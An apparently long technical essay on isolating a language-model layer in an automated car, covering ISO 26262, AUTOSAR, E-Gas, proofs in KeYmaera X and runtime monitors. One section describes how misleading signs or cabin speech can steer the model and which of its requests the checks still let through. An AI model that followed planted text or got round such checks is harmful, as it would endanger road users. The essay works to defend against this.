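The car first has to distinguish being stuck from waiting correctly. Pal's software runs a timer while the car is slower than 0.8 m/s and resets it at red or yellow lights, inside junctions and when a pedestrian is within 10 m. After ten seconds, the software requests an escape plan if every path except stopping is blocked. The resets prevent the car from edging toward people or through a red light, but they also prevent the software from requesting an escape plan inside a junction, where a stranded car does the most harm.

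### Letting the model propose a way out

A language model is in some respects well suited to resolving deadlock, because the car is standing still, so a slow answer does little harm, and the right action depends on why the car is stuck. A car with only a fixed list of escape maneuvers would treat a truck that is unloading the same as one waiting in a queue.

In Pal's design, the prompt for an escape script describes the lanes, the six nearest road users and the blocked paths. The model's script can make the car creep forward, move sideways, stop or wait, and can lift or restore the ban on crossing lane markings. The limits of ten commands, 1.5 m/s and 4.5 m from the route still apply, as does the emergency brake. In simulation, the car carried out an escape plan in three of eight deadlocks.

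The speed limit makes most mistakes easy to stop. At 1.5 m/s, a car that takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about half a meter. But the limit also makes passing the truck more dangerous. The car needs 40 m in the oncoming lane, which takes about 27 seconds at 1.5 m/s. An oncoming car at 15 m/s would cover 400 m in that time, so the gap would have to be at least 440 m, compared with 115 m when passing at 8 m/s. A slow escape plan is therefore suitable for backing off or moving over for a better view, but the pass itself should go through the normal planner and its checks.

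Pal restricts how far the car may move sideways and how many commands it may receive, but sets no maximum distance for a single forward creep. A safer design would allow perhaps 3 m at a time and require each move to end somewhere the car could safely remain, which excludes the middle of the oncoming lane. The software would recheck the car's surroundings before each new move.

Before the car starts, code should also simulate the whole plan exactly as the car would carry it out. In Pal's current software, a 3 m shift to the left followed by a 3 m shift to the right leaves the car 3 m to the right of its route, because the code reads each number as a position, not a movement. If the model planned the second shift to return the car to the center, its reasoning would be correct, but the car could still hit something at the roadside.

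The command to lift the ban on crossing lane markings gives the model too much authority, because the model could use it to remove a constraint that the checker relies on. The model may request an exception, but the deterministic layer should grant one only when the car's sensors can see far enough along the oncoming lane.

The emergency brake can bring the deadlock back. Pal's software brakes fully if the car is less than 1.5 seconds from a collision. If a car standing 2 m behind the truck crept straight ahead at 1.5 m/s, it would be about 1.3 seconds from a collision, so the brake would stop it again. Engineers could lower the creep speed further or make the car stop farther back, where it has room to steer out. Turning off the brake during an escape would remove the plan's most important protection.

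After a collision, the model should not propose any movement. A speed limit of 1.5 m/s would not have protected the pedestrian in San Francisco, because the car would have dragged her the same 20 feet in about four seconds.

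## Keeping faults in one layer from reaching the other

A checker, safety filter or fallback controller protects the car only if it runs on time and uses correct data. A failing language-model layer can prevent that even if the deterministic layer rejects every bad plan it receives. The model's software might overwrite memory that the brake calculation uses, occupy the processor when that calculation is due, or flood the network that carries the brake command.

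ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls it a cascading failure when the failure of one part makes another part fail. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains the standard's remedy, "freedom from interference." A piece of software is free from interference by another if no failure of the other can make it fail.

The standard also grades safety functions by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions below A are labeled QM, for ordinary quality management. When software of different grades shares a computer, engineers must either develop all of it to the highest grade or ensure freedom from interference, according to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that standardizes vehicle software. Nobody knows how to develop a language model to the grade of a brake controller, so engineers have to isolate it.

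| Failure in the language-model layer | Possible effect on the deterministic layer | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the wrong memory | Changes a measured distance | Memory partitions, separate processor |
| Takes too much processor time or memory bandwidth | Braking starts late | Time budgets, reserved bandwidth |
| Floods the network | A brake command has to wait | Gateway, reserved time slots |
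| Corrupts or repeats messages | The car acts on a garbled or outdated request | Checksums, counters |
| Goes silent | Software waits for an answer | Timeouts, watchdog timers |

### Sharing a computer

Memory partitioning gives each program its own region of memory. If a program tries to write outside its region, the hardware blocks the write and reports an error. A hypervisor extends the idea by dividing one computer into several virtual machines, so the language model and the control software can each run on its own operating system.

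AUTOSAR lists several gaps in this protection. Programs within one partition can still corrupt each other, so the model and the checker must run in separate partitions. Some memory protection units restrict only the memory access of the processor core they are built into. Other cores, and devices that copy data without going through the processor, can bypass them. Language models usually run on a graphics processor, which moves large amounts of data itself, so engineers have to restrict its access separately.

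Partitions also don't stop programs from slowing each other down. To write one token, a model typically reads nearly all of its parameters from memory. A model with 2 billion one-byte parameters therefore reads about 2 GB per token, or 100 GB per second at 50 tokens per second. The control loop may then have to wait for its own data, even though the model never accesses that data. *H-MBR* (2025) addresses this by having the hypervisor reserve memory bandwidth.

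Processor time needs similar limits. Suppose the tracking controller runs every 10 ms and needs 3 ms each time, but a higher-priority task that normally takes 2 ms takes 8 ms. The controller misses its deadline although nothing is wrong with it. A check on deadlines alone would flag the controller instead of the faulty task, so AUTOSAR's operating system limits the causes of missed deadlines. It caps how long each task may run, how long it may block a shared resource and how often it may start. With a 2 ms cap on the higher-priority task, the system interrupts that task and the controller finishes on time.

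A separate processor removes more of these problems. Texas Instruments' Jacinto vehicle chips include a "safety island", a small controller with its own voltage supply, clock, reset and peripherals. It can continue its safety functions if the main part of the chip crashes or hangs. Firewalls on the chip restrict which requests from other parts can reach it.

Engineers must also decide which functions to separate. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) points out that running every redundant path on one driver-assistance computer defeats the purpose of having them. One of its alternatives runs the normal driving function on one computer and the safety function on two cores of another. Those cores work in lockstep, executing the same instructions while the hardware compares the results.

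### NVIDIA's Halos OS

Halos OS is a commercial platform built around this kind of partitioning. NVIDIA describes the platform's base layer, Halos Core, as compliant with ASIL D. In this layer, a hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere can't reach the vehicle controls. The layer also includes software for running large language models. Above it, a deterministic scheduler gives programs predictable timing. Carmakers can combine Alpamayo models with the rule-based safety functions in the top layer, which include automatic emergency braking.

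NVIDIA (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS 6.0, a predecessor of Halos Core, to ASIL D. Such a certificate supports the claim that the operating system keeps programs apart. It doesn't cover the decisions of a model running in one of the partitions, and a carmaker could still weaken the isolation by giving that model's partition access to the brake network.

Halos OS also passes data between programs without copying it, which saves time. The sender and receiver in such schemes normally share memory, so the system has to prevent the sender from changing a message while the receiver is reading it. Otherwise the controller could drive a different trajectory from the one the checker approved. AUTOSAR lists data that changes during a read among the memory faults engineers must consider.

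### Protecting messages

Even between well-isolated computers, messages can arrive damaged, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. Vehicle software handles this with end-to-end protection:

1. The sender adds a counter that increases with every message.
2. It calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the data, the counter and an identifier for that type of message.
3. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs.
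4. If the counter hasn't changed, the message is a repeat. If it has skipped a value, a message is missing.
5. If no new message arrives in time, the receiver treats the sender as silent.

The checksum must be long enough for the message. A randomly scrambled message has a 1 in 256 chance of matching an 8-bit checksum, compared with about 1 in 4 billion for a 32-bit one. AUTOSAR's two 8-bit formats support ASIL D only for messages of up to 30 or 42 bytes, depending on the format. A trajectory of 64 points, with two 4-byte coordinates each, takes 512 bytes, so it needs the 32-bit checksum.

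If the language model hangs but the program that sends its answers keeps running, that program may resend "keep lane, 15 m/s" with a fresh counter each time, and every message would pass although the answer is old. The protected data should therefore include the snapshot time stored with each answer. A bad request in the right form would still pass, as it does with the parser.

### Floods and silence

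A CAN bus, the traditional network between vehicle control units, sends the waiting message with the lowest identifier first. A faulty unit that constantly sends a low-numbered message could therefore hold up the brake command. The usual defense is to connect the model's computer to that network only through a gateway, a small computer that forwards only listed messages and only at a set rate. If the model's computer sends 10,000 requests a second, a gateway limited to 10 a second keeps the rest off the control network. Some networks also reserve time slots, so a brake command can be sent on schedule however busy the other senders are.

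If the model stops responding, the fault is easier to handle because the deterministic layer can drive or stop without the model, but the software still has to detect the failure. AUTOSAR describes a check that measures the time between two points in a program but evaluates it only when the program reaches the second point, so the check never runs if the model starts an answer and doesn't finish. A periodic check catches this failure because it requires a sign of activity at regular intervals.

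A hardware watchdog timer covers crashes that leave no software running to do the checking. The software must restart the timer regularly, or the watchdog resets the computer. A reset is reasonable for the model's computer but would be dangerous for the only computer that controls the brakes, since a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m during every second of the restart. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 rests on the unstated assumption that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle safe, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating. The deterministic layer therefore needs a second controller that can take over.

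### Limits in the steering and brakes

The steering and brake electronics can reject extreme commands regardless of what caused them, but a useful limit depends on speed. For a car with 2.8 m between its axles, the front-wheel angle that produces a sideways acceleration `a` at speed `v` is roughly `2.8 × a / v²` radians. If engineers allow 3 m/s², the wheels may turn about 19° at 5 m/s but only about 2° at 15 m/s. A single fixed limit would be too loose on a fast road or too tight for parking.

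Even within the 3 m/s² limit, the car can still move 3.5 m sideways, into the oncoming lane, in about 1.5 seconds.

The electronics also need a safe response to their own faults. Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ microcontroller* describes an electric power steering design whose safe state cuts the current to the motor and lets it turn freely. A driver can then steer by hand, but the same response would leave a robotaxi with no driver unable to steer.

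### The engine-control model

Carmakers have contained faults in this way for decades, in electronic accelerators. When a wire replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine, a software error could make a car accelerate by itself. A working group of German manufacturers standardized a defense called E-Gas, which *EGAS Architecture Concept* divides into three levels:

- Level 1 runs the engine and checks its own sensors and outputs.
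- Level 2 monitors level 1 and triggers a response if it detects a fault.
- Level 3 checks, with an independent part, that the controller itself still works. It sends test questions and can trigger a response if the answers are wrong.

Level 2 only has to calculate the maximum allowable engine torque, not the best one. If the pedal position allows at most 80 newton-meters and the engine is producing 150, something is wrong, whatever the cause. Level 2 is therefore much simpler than the function it monitors, and the E-Gas guidelines call for simple monitoring.

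Level 3 covers faults that a checker can't reliably find in itself. A processor with a damaged arithmetic unit may calculate a wrong stopping distance and then fail to report the damage, because the report depends on the same processor. The guidelines also require testing the shutoff paths in every driving cycle. Otherwise, a rarely used fallback could be broken for months before anyone noticed.

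In a car with a language model, the model and its planner would form level 1 and the checker level 2, and a separate chip would test the checker's computer. Texas Instruments (2023) considers E-Gas suitable for other applications if its diagnostics and timing fit them. dSPACE, which makes development equipment for carmakers, already bases the safety layers of its MicroAutoBox III on the same three levels.

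The comparison has limits. The pedal directly measures what the driver wants, so level 2 can calculate an upper limit from it, but no sensor measures whether a car should pass a delivery truck. An engine controller can also shut down the engine as a last resort. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) assigns only ASIL B to preventing unintended acceleration and QM to preventing a loss of acceleration. Loss of steering in a driverless car is far more serious. *EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends the three levels for systems up to ASIL B and suggests looking to aviation for systems that must keep working after a fault.

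### Why the model can't take half of an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition, a method in ISO 26262, lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two redundant parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the splits for ASIL D as C plus A, or B plus B. Engineers write the result as "ASIL B(D)" to show the original grade. The B plus B split may seem to suit this design, with one B for the language-model layer and the other for the checker.

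But each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone. If the requirement is to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, the model would have to do this by itself, with evidence that meets ASIL B. Engineers normally produce such evidence by tracing requirements to code and testing that code systematically. A neural network's behavior comes from its trained parameters, which nobody can trace to requirements in this way. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concluded that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learning software. Choosing ASIL A instead of ASIL B reduces the evidence required but doesn't solve this problem.

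The parts must also be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if they aren't, both keep the original grade. A model and a checker that rely on the same camera and object list would have difficulty meeting this condition.

The remaining option is D plus QM, which *ASIL Decomposition*, a set of engineering notes, lists on the condition that the parts are fully independent. The deterministic layer must then meet the whole requirement on its own. As with runtime assurance in general, developers can retrain the model without repeating the work on that layer, provided the isolation and the interface stay the same.

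In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building redundancy into the model itself. Separate encoders would process each type of sensor data, so the model could keep working if one sensor failed. This may make a model more robust, but it is weak support for decomposition because the encoders feed one shared internal representation. In the implementation they outline, the software also merges lidar and camera data before a single vision transformer processes both, so an error there affects everything that follows. They leave verifying the encoders' independence to future work.

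A QM label doesn't make the model harmless either. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn that AI components labelled QM can contribute to hazards, although safety analyses have traditionally left QM components out. The part of ISO 26262 that covers decomposition also excludes nominal performance, or how well a system drives when nothing is broken, so a model that runs without malfunctioning but mistakes a queue for a delivery has no fault in the standard's sense.

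### When one error defeats both layers

Partitions stop a failure from spreading, but they don't help when one cause affects both layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

Suppose the model proposes 1 unsafe plan per 1,000 hours, and the checker misses 1 unsafe plan in 10,000. If the two errors are independent, the car accepts an unsafe plan at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once every 10 million hours.

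Now suppose 1% of the unsafe plans come from a perception error that also affects the checker. For example, the software fails to detect an oncoming motorcycle, so the model proposes passing the truck and the checker finds the lane clear. The checker misses all of these plans, which adds 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ missed plans per hour and makes the total about a hundred times higher than before. The last column applies each rate to a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day.

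| Unsafe plans with a shared cause | Accepted per hour | In the fleet, one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 days |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 91 days |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 days |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 day |

Not every accepted plan leads to a crash, but the comparison shows that reducing shared causes helps more than improving the checker. With 1% shared causes, a checker that missed a tenth as many of the other plans would lower the total rate by only about 1%, while halving the shared causes would nearly halve it. This is why ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis, in which engineers search for single causes that could defeat two safeguards. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities* calls this analysis resource-intensive because it covers every sub-part of a design.

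The best remedy is to give the checker its own sensors and perception software. If the model relies on cameras, the checker could use lidar and radar. Its perception can also be simpler, because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way, not identify or interpret it.

Running two obstacle detection systems costs money and uses electrical power and computing time, and the two will sometimes disagree. Suppose each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm once per 100 hours. If the car brakes whenever either one detects an obstacle, it misses only 1 in a million, provided the errors are independent, but it brakes unnecessarily about once every 50 hours. Requiring both to agree before the car brakes would almost eliminate false alarms but roughly double the missed obstacles.

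Separate sensors still share some causes of error. Heavy spray can affect cameras and lidar together, and both may use the same map, clock or power supply. A second sensor also doesn't help the car judge whether a truck is waiting in a queue.

### Words that mislead the model

A vision-language model can read text in the street, and a voice assistant receives whatever people say in the cabin. Language models have no reliable way to separate information from instructions, so misleading text or speech can change what a model proposes. This can happen by accident, as with an old sign left beside the road, or deliberately.

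The boundary limits the damage according to what the misled model requests.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| An action outside the permitted list | The parser rejects it |
| A speed above the planner's limit | The car keeps to the planner's limit |
| A path through an obstacle the sensors detect | The checker rejects it |
| An unnecessary stop or a pointless detour | The car may carry it out |
| Passing a queue while the oncoming lane is clear | The car may carry it out |

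The first three results depend on the deterministic layer never taking its limits from the model. If the interface lets the model lift a rule, such as the ban on crossing lane markings, misleading words can cause the model to lift it. The model processes speech, signs and images together, so code that receives a request usually can't tell which input produced it. This makes it hard to let passengers' speech affect only comfort and destination, as engineers might want. A stricter design sends cabin speech to a separate assistant with its own short list of allowed requests.

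Independent sensors help against misleading text, because text that misleads a model doesn't hide a truck from a lidar. Failure rates like those above don't apply to deliberate deception. A person can choose a place where a wrong but permitted maneuver would do the most harm, and a sign that misleads one car may mislead every car in the fleet that passes it.

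## What can be proved about the deterministic layer

Isolation keeps the deterministic layer running when the language model fails, but the layer may still contain mistakes. Engineers can't assign any part of an ASIL D requirement to the model, so they need strong evidence that the deterministic layer meets the whole requirement. People who call such a layer "verified" may mean any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

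| Claim | In the truck example | Supporting methods | Mistake that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code meets its specification | The software brakes whenever the gap is below the specified limit | Reviews, tests, static analysis, timing analysis | The specified limit is too short |
| The specification keeps the modeled car safe | A car that obeys the limit never hits the truck | Mathematical proof | The real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones |
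| The model matches the road | The brakes deliver 6 m/s², and the truck is where the sensors place it | Measurements, road tests, runtime monitors | A condition that nobody tested or monitored |

### From the specification to the code

The software part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), lists development methods and how strongly ISO recommends each one at each ASIL. Developers may use other methods if they can justify them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the 2011 edition's list of methods for checking a unit of code, which includes walk-throughs, inspections, static analysis and formal verification (mathematical proof).

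Testing remains the basis of verification. According to a summary by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, ISO highly recommends requirements-based tests at every ASIL, but highly recommends fault injection, in which testers cause errors on purpose, only at ASIL D.

Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) explains that branch coverage is suitable for ASIL A to C, while ISO highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for ASIL D. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of a decision independently, as *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) defines it. Take this line of code:

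`if (gap < limit or sensor_fault) brake()`

Suppose the code makes the car brake if the gap is short or the sensor is faulty. Two tests with a working sensor, one with a short gap and one with a long gap, cover both branches, but neither shows whether a sensor fault alone would make the car brake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition can affect the outcome on its own, so it adds a third test with a long gap and a faulty sensor. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. But tests can cover every existing line of code without revealing a missing rule, such as one for a truck that rolls backward.

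Static analysis examines code without running it and can consider every possible input at once. The formula from earlier for discarding old answers shows why this helps:

`t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a`

When the car approaches the stopped truck at a steady speed, a is zero, so the computer divides zero by zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is "not a number", and any check of whether that value is zero or less is false. The software could then keep an outdated answer that it should discard. An analyzer that tracks the range of a will flag the division, even though a tester might never try exactly zero. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, notes that an annex to the standard also lists static analysis as a way to show that software has no memory faults.

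### The longest the code can take

A brake command must arrive on time as well as be correct, so engineers need to know the program's worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take on a given processor. Measurements give only the longest time observed, so engineers also calculate an upper bound. They limit how many times each loop can repeat, find the slowest path through the code and allow for slow memory accesses.

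If the brake calculation needs at most 20 microseconds for each of up to 64 objects and 0.7 ms for everything else, it takes at most about 2 ms. Without a cap on the number of objects, its running time would have no bound, so the specification must state which objects to drop when a crowded street has more than 64.

Programs on other processor cores can delay memory accesses. If the brake calculation makes 10,000 accesses and each may wait an extra 100 nanoseconds, the bound rises to about 3 ms. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) addresses such delays. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) warns that interference between cores can easily negate the benefits of using more than one.

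These methods are costly, which is a good reason to keep the deterministic layer small. *Assisted Coverage Closure* notes that developers of safety-critical software generally use formal methods only for small, critical sections. Large driving systems are often harder to verify. *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, by Tabani and colleagues, measured how well Apollo follows the standard and observed that much driving software was not written specifically for cars. Code written with proof in mind is easier to check. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* maps the company's process for SPARK, a programming language designed for machine-checked proof, to the standard's clauses.

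The 2018 edition of the software part is still current. ISO confirmed it in 2024 but now lists it for revision, and DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, says that work began in October 2024. Other parts are further along. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), a draft of the part on supporting processes, entered a 12-week ballot on October 14, 2026, and ISO opened a ballot on the hardware part the same day.

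### Proving that the braking rule works

A car can hit a truck even if its code meets the specification, because the specified braking distance may be too short. To rule this out, engineers can prove that the braking rule works for every speed and distance in a model of the car.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It uses differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs about highway lane and intersection controllers among the uses of KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

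In a simple model of the truck example, the car is at position x with speed v, and the back of the truck is at m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses either to accelerate at up to A or to brake at b. The car must never pass m. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that remains true throughout the drive:

`v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`

Dividing by 2b shows its meaning: the stopping distance is never longer than the gap. The proof has four steps:

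1. **The invariant holds at the start.** This is an assumption, because no controller can save a car that is already too close to stop.
2. **The invariant implies safety.** Since v² can't be negative, m − x can't be negative either, so the car hasn't passed the truck.
3. **Braking preserves it.** While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate −2bv, and so does 2b(m − x). The difference between them stays the same.
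4. **Accelerating preserves it if the gap is long enough.** After ε seconds at A, the speed is v + Aε and the car has covered vε + ½Aε². The invariant must still hold then:

`(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − ½Aε²)`

Multiplying this out gives the condition that the controller must check before it accelerates:

`2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)`

The required gap grows with the time spent accelerating, so a gap long enough for the full ε seconds is also long enough for any shorter time. Every choice the controller can make therefore preserves the invariant, however many times it chooses.

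With v = 15 m/s, A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the right side is 225 + 8 × 1.505 = 237.04. Dividing by 2b = 12 gives a minimum gap of about 19.8 m. Stopping from 15 m/s takes 18.75 m of this, and the remaining meter covers one more step of acceleration. If the gap is shorter, the controller must brake.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rest of the software decides to accelerate, so retraining the language model doesn't affect it. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a similar proof, in which the main controller may request any acceleration and a safety controller brakes when necessary.

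Safety proofs can be misleading, though. A car that always brakes meets this safety condition but never goes anywhere, so engineers also need to prove that the car can make progress. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a less obvious problem. Suppose the model assumes that at every step the obstacle is far enough away for the car to stop. If a faulty controller drives too close, that assumption holds only if the obstacle has moved farther away, so the proof covers only those cases. With the weak invariant x ≤ m, KeYmaera X can then prove the faulty controller safe. The stronger invariant used above prevents this because it requires the controller itself to keep the stopping distance within the gap.

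Once someone has written a proof, checking it takes little computing time. For a car with other vehicles in front or behind, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports six proofs that took about 74 seconds in total, the largest with more than 25,000 steps. Finding the right invariant and guiding the prover still takes an expert.

### When the road differs from the model

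The proof assumes that the controller acts on time, that the sensors measure the gap correctly and that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² immediately. The table gives calculated results for cases in which one of these assumptions is wrong and the car starts to accelerate at a gap of exactly 19.8 m, the shortest the rule permits.

| What differs from the model | Gap the car should have required | Speed at which it hits the truck |
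|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.8 m | None (it stops just in time) |
| The controller acts after 0.1 s, not 0.05 s | 20.8 m | 3.5 m/s |
| The truck is 2 m closer than measured | 21.8 m | 4.9 m/s |
| The brakes take 0.2 s to respond | 23.8 m | 7.0 m/s |
| Ice halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 38.8 m | 10.7 m/s |

Ice has the largest effect. It nearly doubles the required gap, and a car that relies on the old limit hits the truck at 38 km/h. The code follows its specification and the proof contains no error, but the assumed value of b is wrong. The timing bound also matters, because a controller delay of a twentieth of a second is enough to cause a collision.

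*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) acknowledges that a safety proof covers a real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, addresses this by deriving runtime monitors from the verified model:

1. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the requested command satisfies the conditions in the proof. For the truck, this is the minimum gap for accelerating.
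2. After the step, it compares the measured change in speed and position with the changes that the model allows.
3. If they don't match, the proof no longer applies, and the car switches to a fallback.

The first check works like the decision module in the Simplex architecture, except that ModelPlex derives the check's formula from the model and proves it correct. Real sensors are never exact, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the software can only partly observe.

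On ice, the monitor would detect the problem quickly. Braking at 6 m/s² should reduce the speed by 1.2 m/s in 0.2 seconds, but the car slows by only 0.6 m/s. By then, the car is about 16 m from the truck and needs about 35 m to stop. The alarm can tighten the limits for the rest of the trip, but braking can't prevent this collision.

Gentler braking earlier in the trip wouldn't have revealed the ice either. If the planner brakes at 2 m/s² and the tires can provide 3, the car slows as expected. Engineers therefore have to assume weak braking whenever ice is possible, or estimate the grip in some other way. A language model could report that the road looks icy, but its report should only be able to lower b.

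Assuming the worst everywhere makes the car slow and hesitant. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) offers a compromise when an unknown disturbance weakens a vehicle's brakes. The proof uses the worst possible loss of braking, a current estimate of the loss, and a limit on how fast the loss can change with position.

Suppose the car normally brakes at 6 m/s², and a disturbance can reduce that by at most 3 m/s². The loss is currently 0.5 m/s² and can grow by at most 0.05 m/s² for every meter traveled. With the full 3 m/s² loss, stopping from 15 m/s would take 37.5 m, so the loss during the stop can reach at most 0.5 + 0.05 × 37.5, or about 2.4 m/s². The car can rely on the remaining 3.6 m/s², which shortens the worst-case stop to about 31 m. This could work on a gradually steepening hill, but at the edge of an ice patch the grip can disappear within a meter, so the assumed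 limit on how fast the loss grows would be wrong.

### A monitor tested on Autoware

Ishii (2026) applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source driving platform, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. The controller Ishii tested steers the car and sets its speed so that it follows waypoints, each with a position and a target speed. The controller's equations were too complicated for KeYmaera X to handle easily, so Ishii proved the properties of a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii then wrote a monitor by hand to check whether Autoware stayed within those limits.

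The tests used 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which simulates the vehicle's physics in more detail. Ishii divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending when the car reached or missed a waypoint. The table gives the results when the car had to pass within 0.2 m of the waypoint at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the target.

| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
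|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No stretch that met all the conditions missed its waypoint at any accuracy Ishii tried. This experimental result is encouraging, but it doesn't follow from the proof alone. Ishii proved that some sequence of accelerations would bring the car to the waypoint, not that Autoware's controller would choose that sequence. The result also covers only the tasks that produced recordings. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM failed without producing any.

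The conditions did not hold for about 16% of stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. A car that made an emergency stop each time would be impractical, so engineers would have to improve the controller or prove a more permissive model. When Ishii required an accuracy of 0.05 m, the share of AWSIM stretches that met all conditions and reached the waypoint fell to 44%.

The monitor also found accelerations as high as 2.5 m/s² in the recordings, although the controller's settings limit acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction and the monitor allowed up to 1.5. Ishii ran the monitor only on recordings, so it never intervened in the driving. The experiment tested how accurately the car followed a path, not whether it avoided collisions.

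### The objection about perception

The main objection to such proofs is that they cover the easy part. Working out when to brake for a truck at a known distance takes a few lines of algebra, while detecting the truck in heavy rain is much harder. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* leaves detection to a separate component, called situation assessment, which supplies the obstacle's position and speed. The proof does not depend on how that component works, but it does assume that the values are correct.

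Defenders can reply that a proof identifies which assumptions engineers must test. For the truck, these include the gap, the car's speed, the braking the car can rely on, the controller's reaction time and the truck not rolling backward. The algebra also shows how accurate each value must be. If tests show that the measured gap is never more than 2 m too long, the controller can subtract 2 m from every measurement, and the proof holds again. Engineers can then use a tape measure and a large number of test drives to determine whether the perception is good enough.

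This reply is convincing for measurement errors, but less so for objects the car fails to detect. If the software doesn't detect the truck, the model contains no m, and nothing in it requires the car to brake. A ModelPlex monitor that compares the car's speed and position with the model would detect no error until the impact, because the car would be moving exactly as predicted. Only another source of information, such as a separate lidar system, could reveal the mistake.

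The proof also covers only the dangers included in the model. It can show that the car won't drive into the back of the truck, but showing that the car can pass the truck safely requires another proof, with assumptions about oncoming drivers.

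## What evidence the language-model layer needs

The methods that verify a braking rule reveal almost nothing about a language model. The program that runs a model is fairly short. It multiplies and adds billions of trained numbers in much the same order whatever the camera shows, so a single test image can exercise nearly every branch. Full test coverage, which is hard to achieve for a brake controller, is therefore easy to achieve for a model and is little evidence that the model works correctly. Static analysis can still show that the program stays within its memory, but not that the model recognizes a queue, because nobody can define "the truck is waiting in a queue" in terms of camera pixels.

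Engineers build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim, such as "the car doesn't use the oncoming lane to pass queued traffic", split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For the model, the evidence comes from scenario tests, driving statistics and monitoring that continues after release. A safety case can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true, so an independent assessor has to look for what is missing.

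### How much driving it takes to show a low failure rate

If failures happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of driving n hours without one is e^(−rn). When testers observe no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three:

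`r ≤ 3/n`

The table applies it to the fleet from the earlier example, in which 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day.

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 82 years |

The last row is the rate that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware faults at ASIL D. At an average of 15 m/s, the fleet would have to cover about 16 billion kilometers to demonstrate that rate. One failure would raise the required testing to about 474 million hours. The rule also assumes that the test hours resemble later driving, that testers notice every failure and that the software stays the same throughout.

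### What a checker changes

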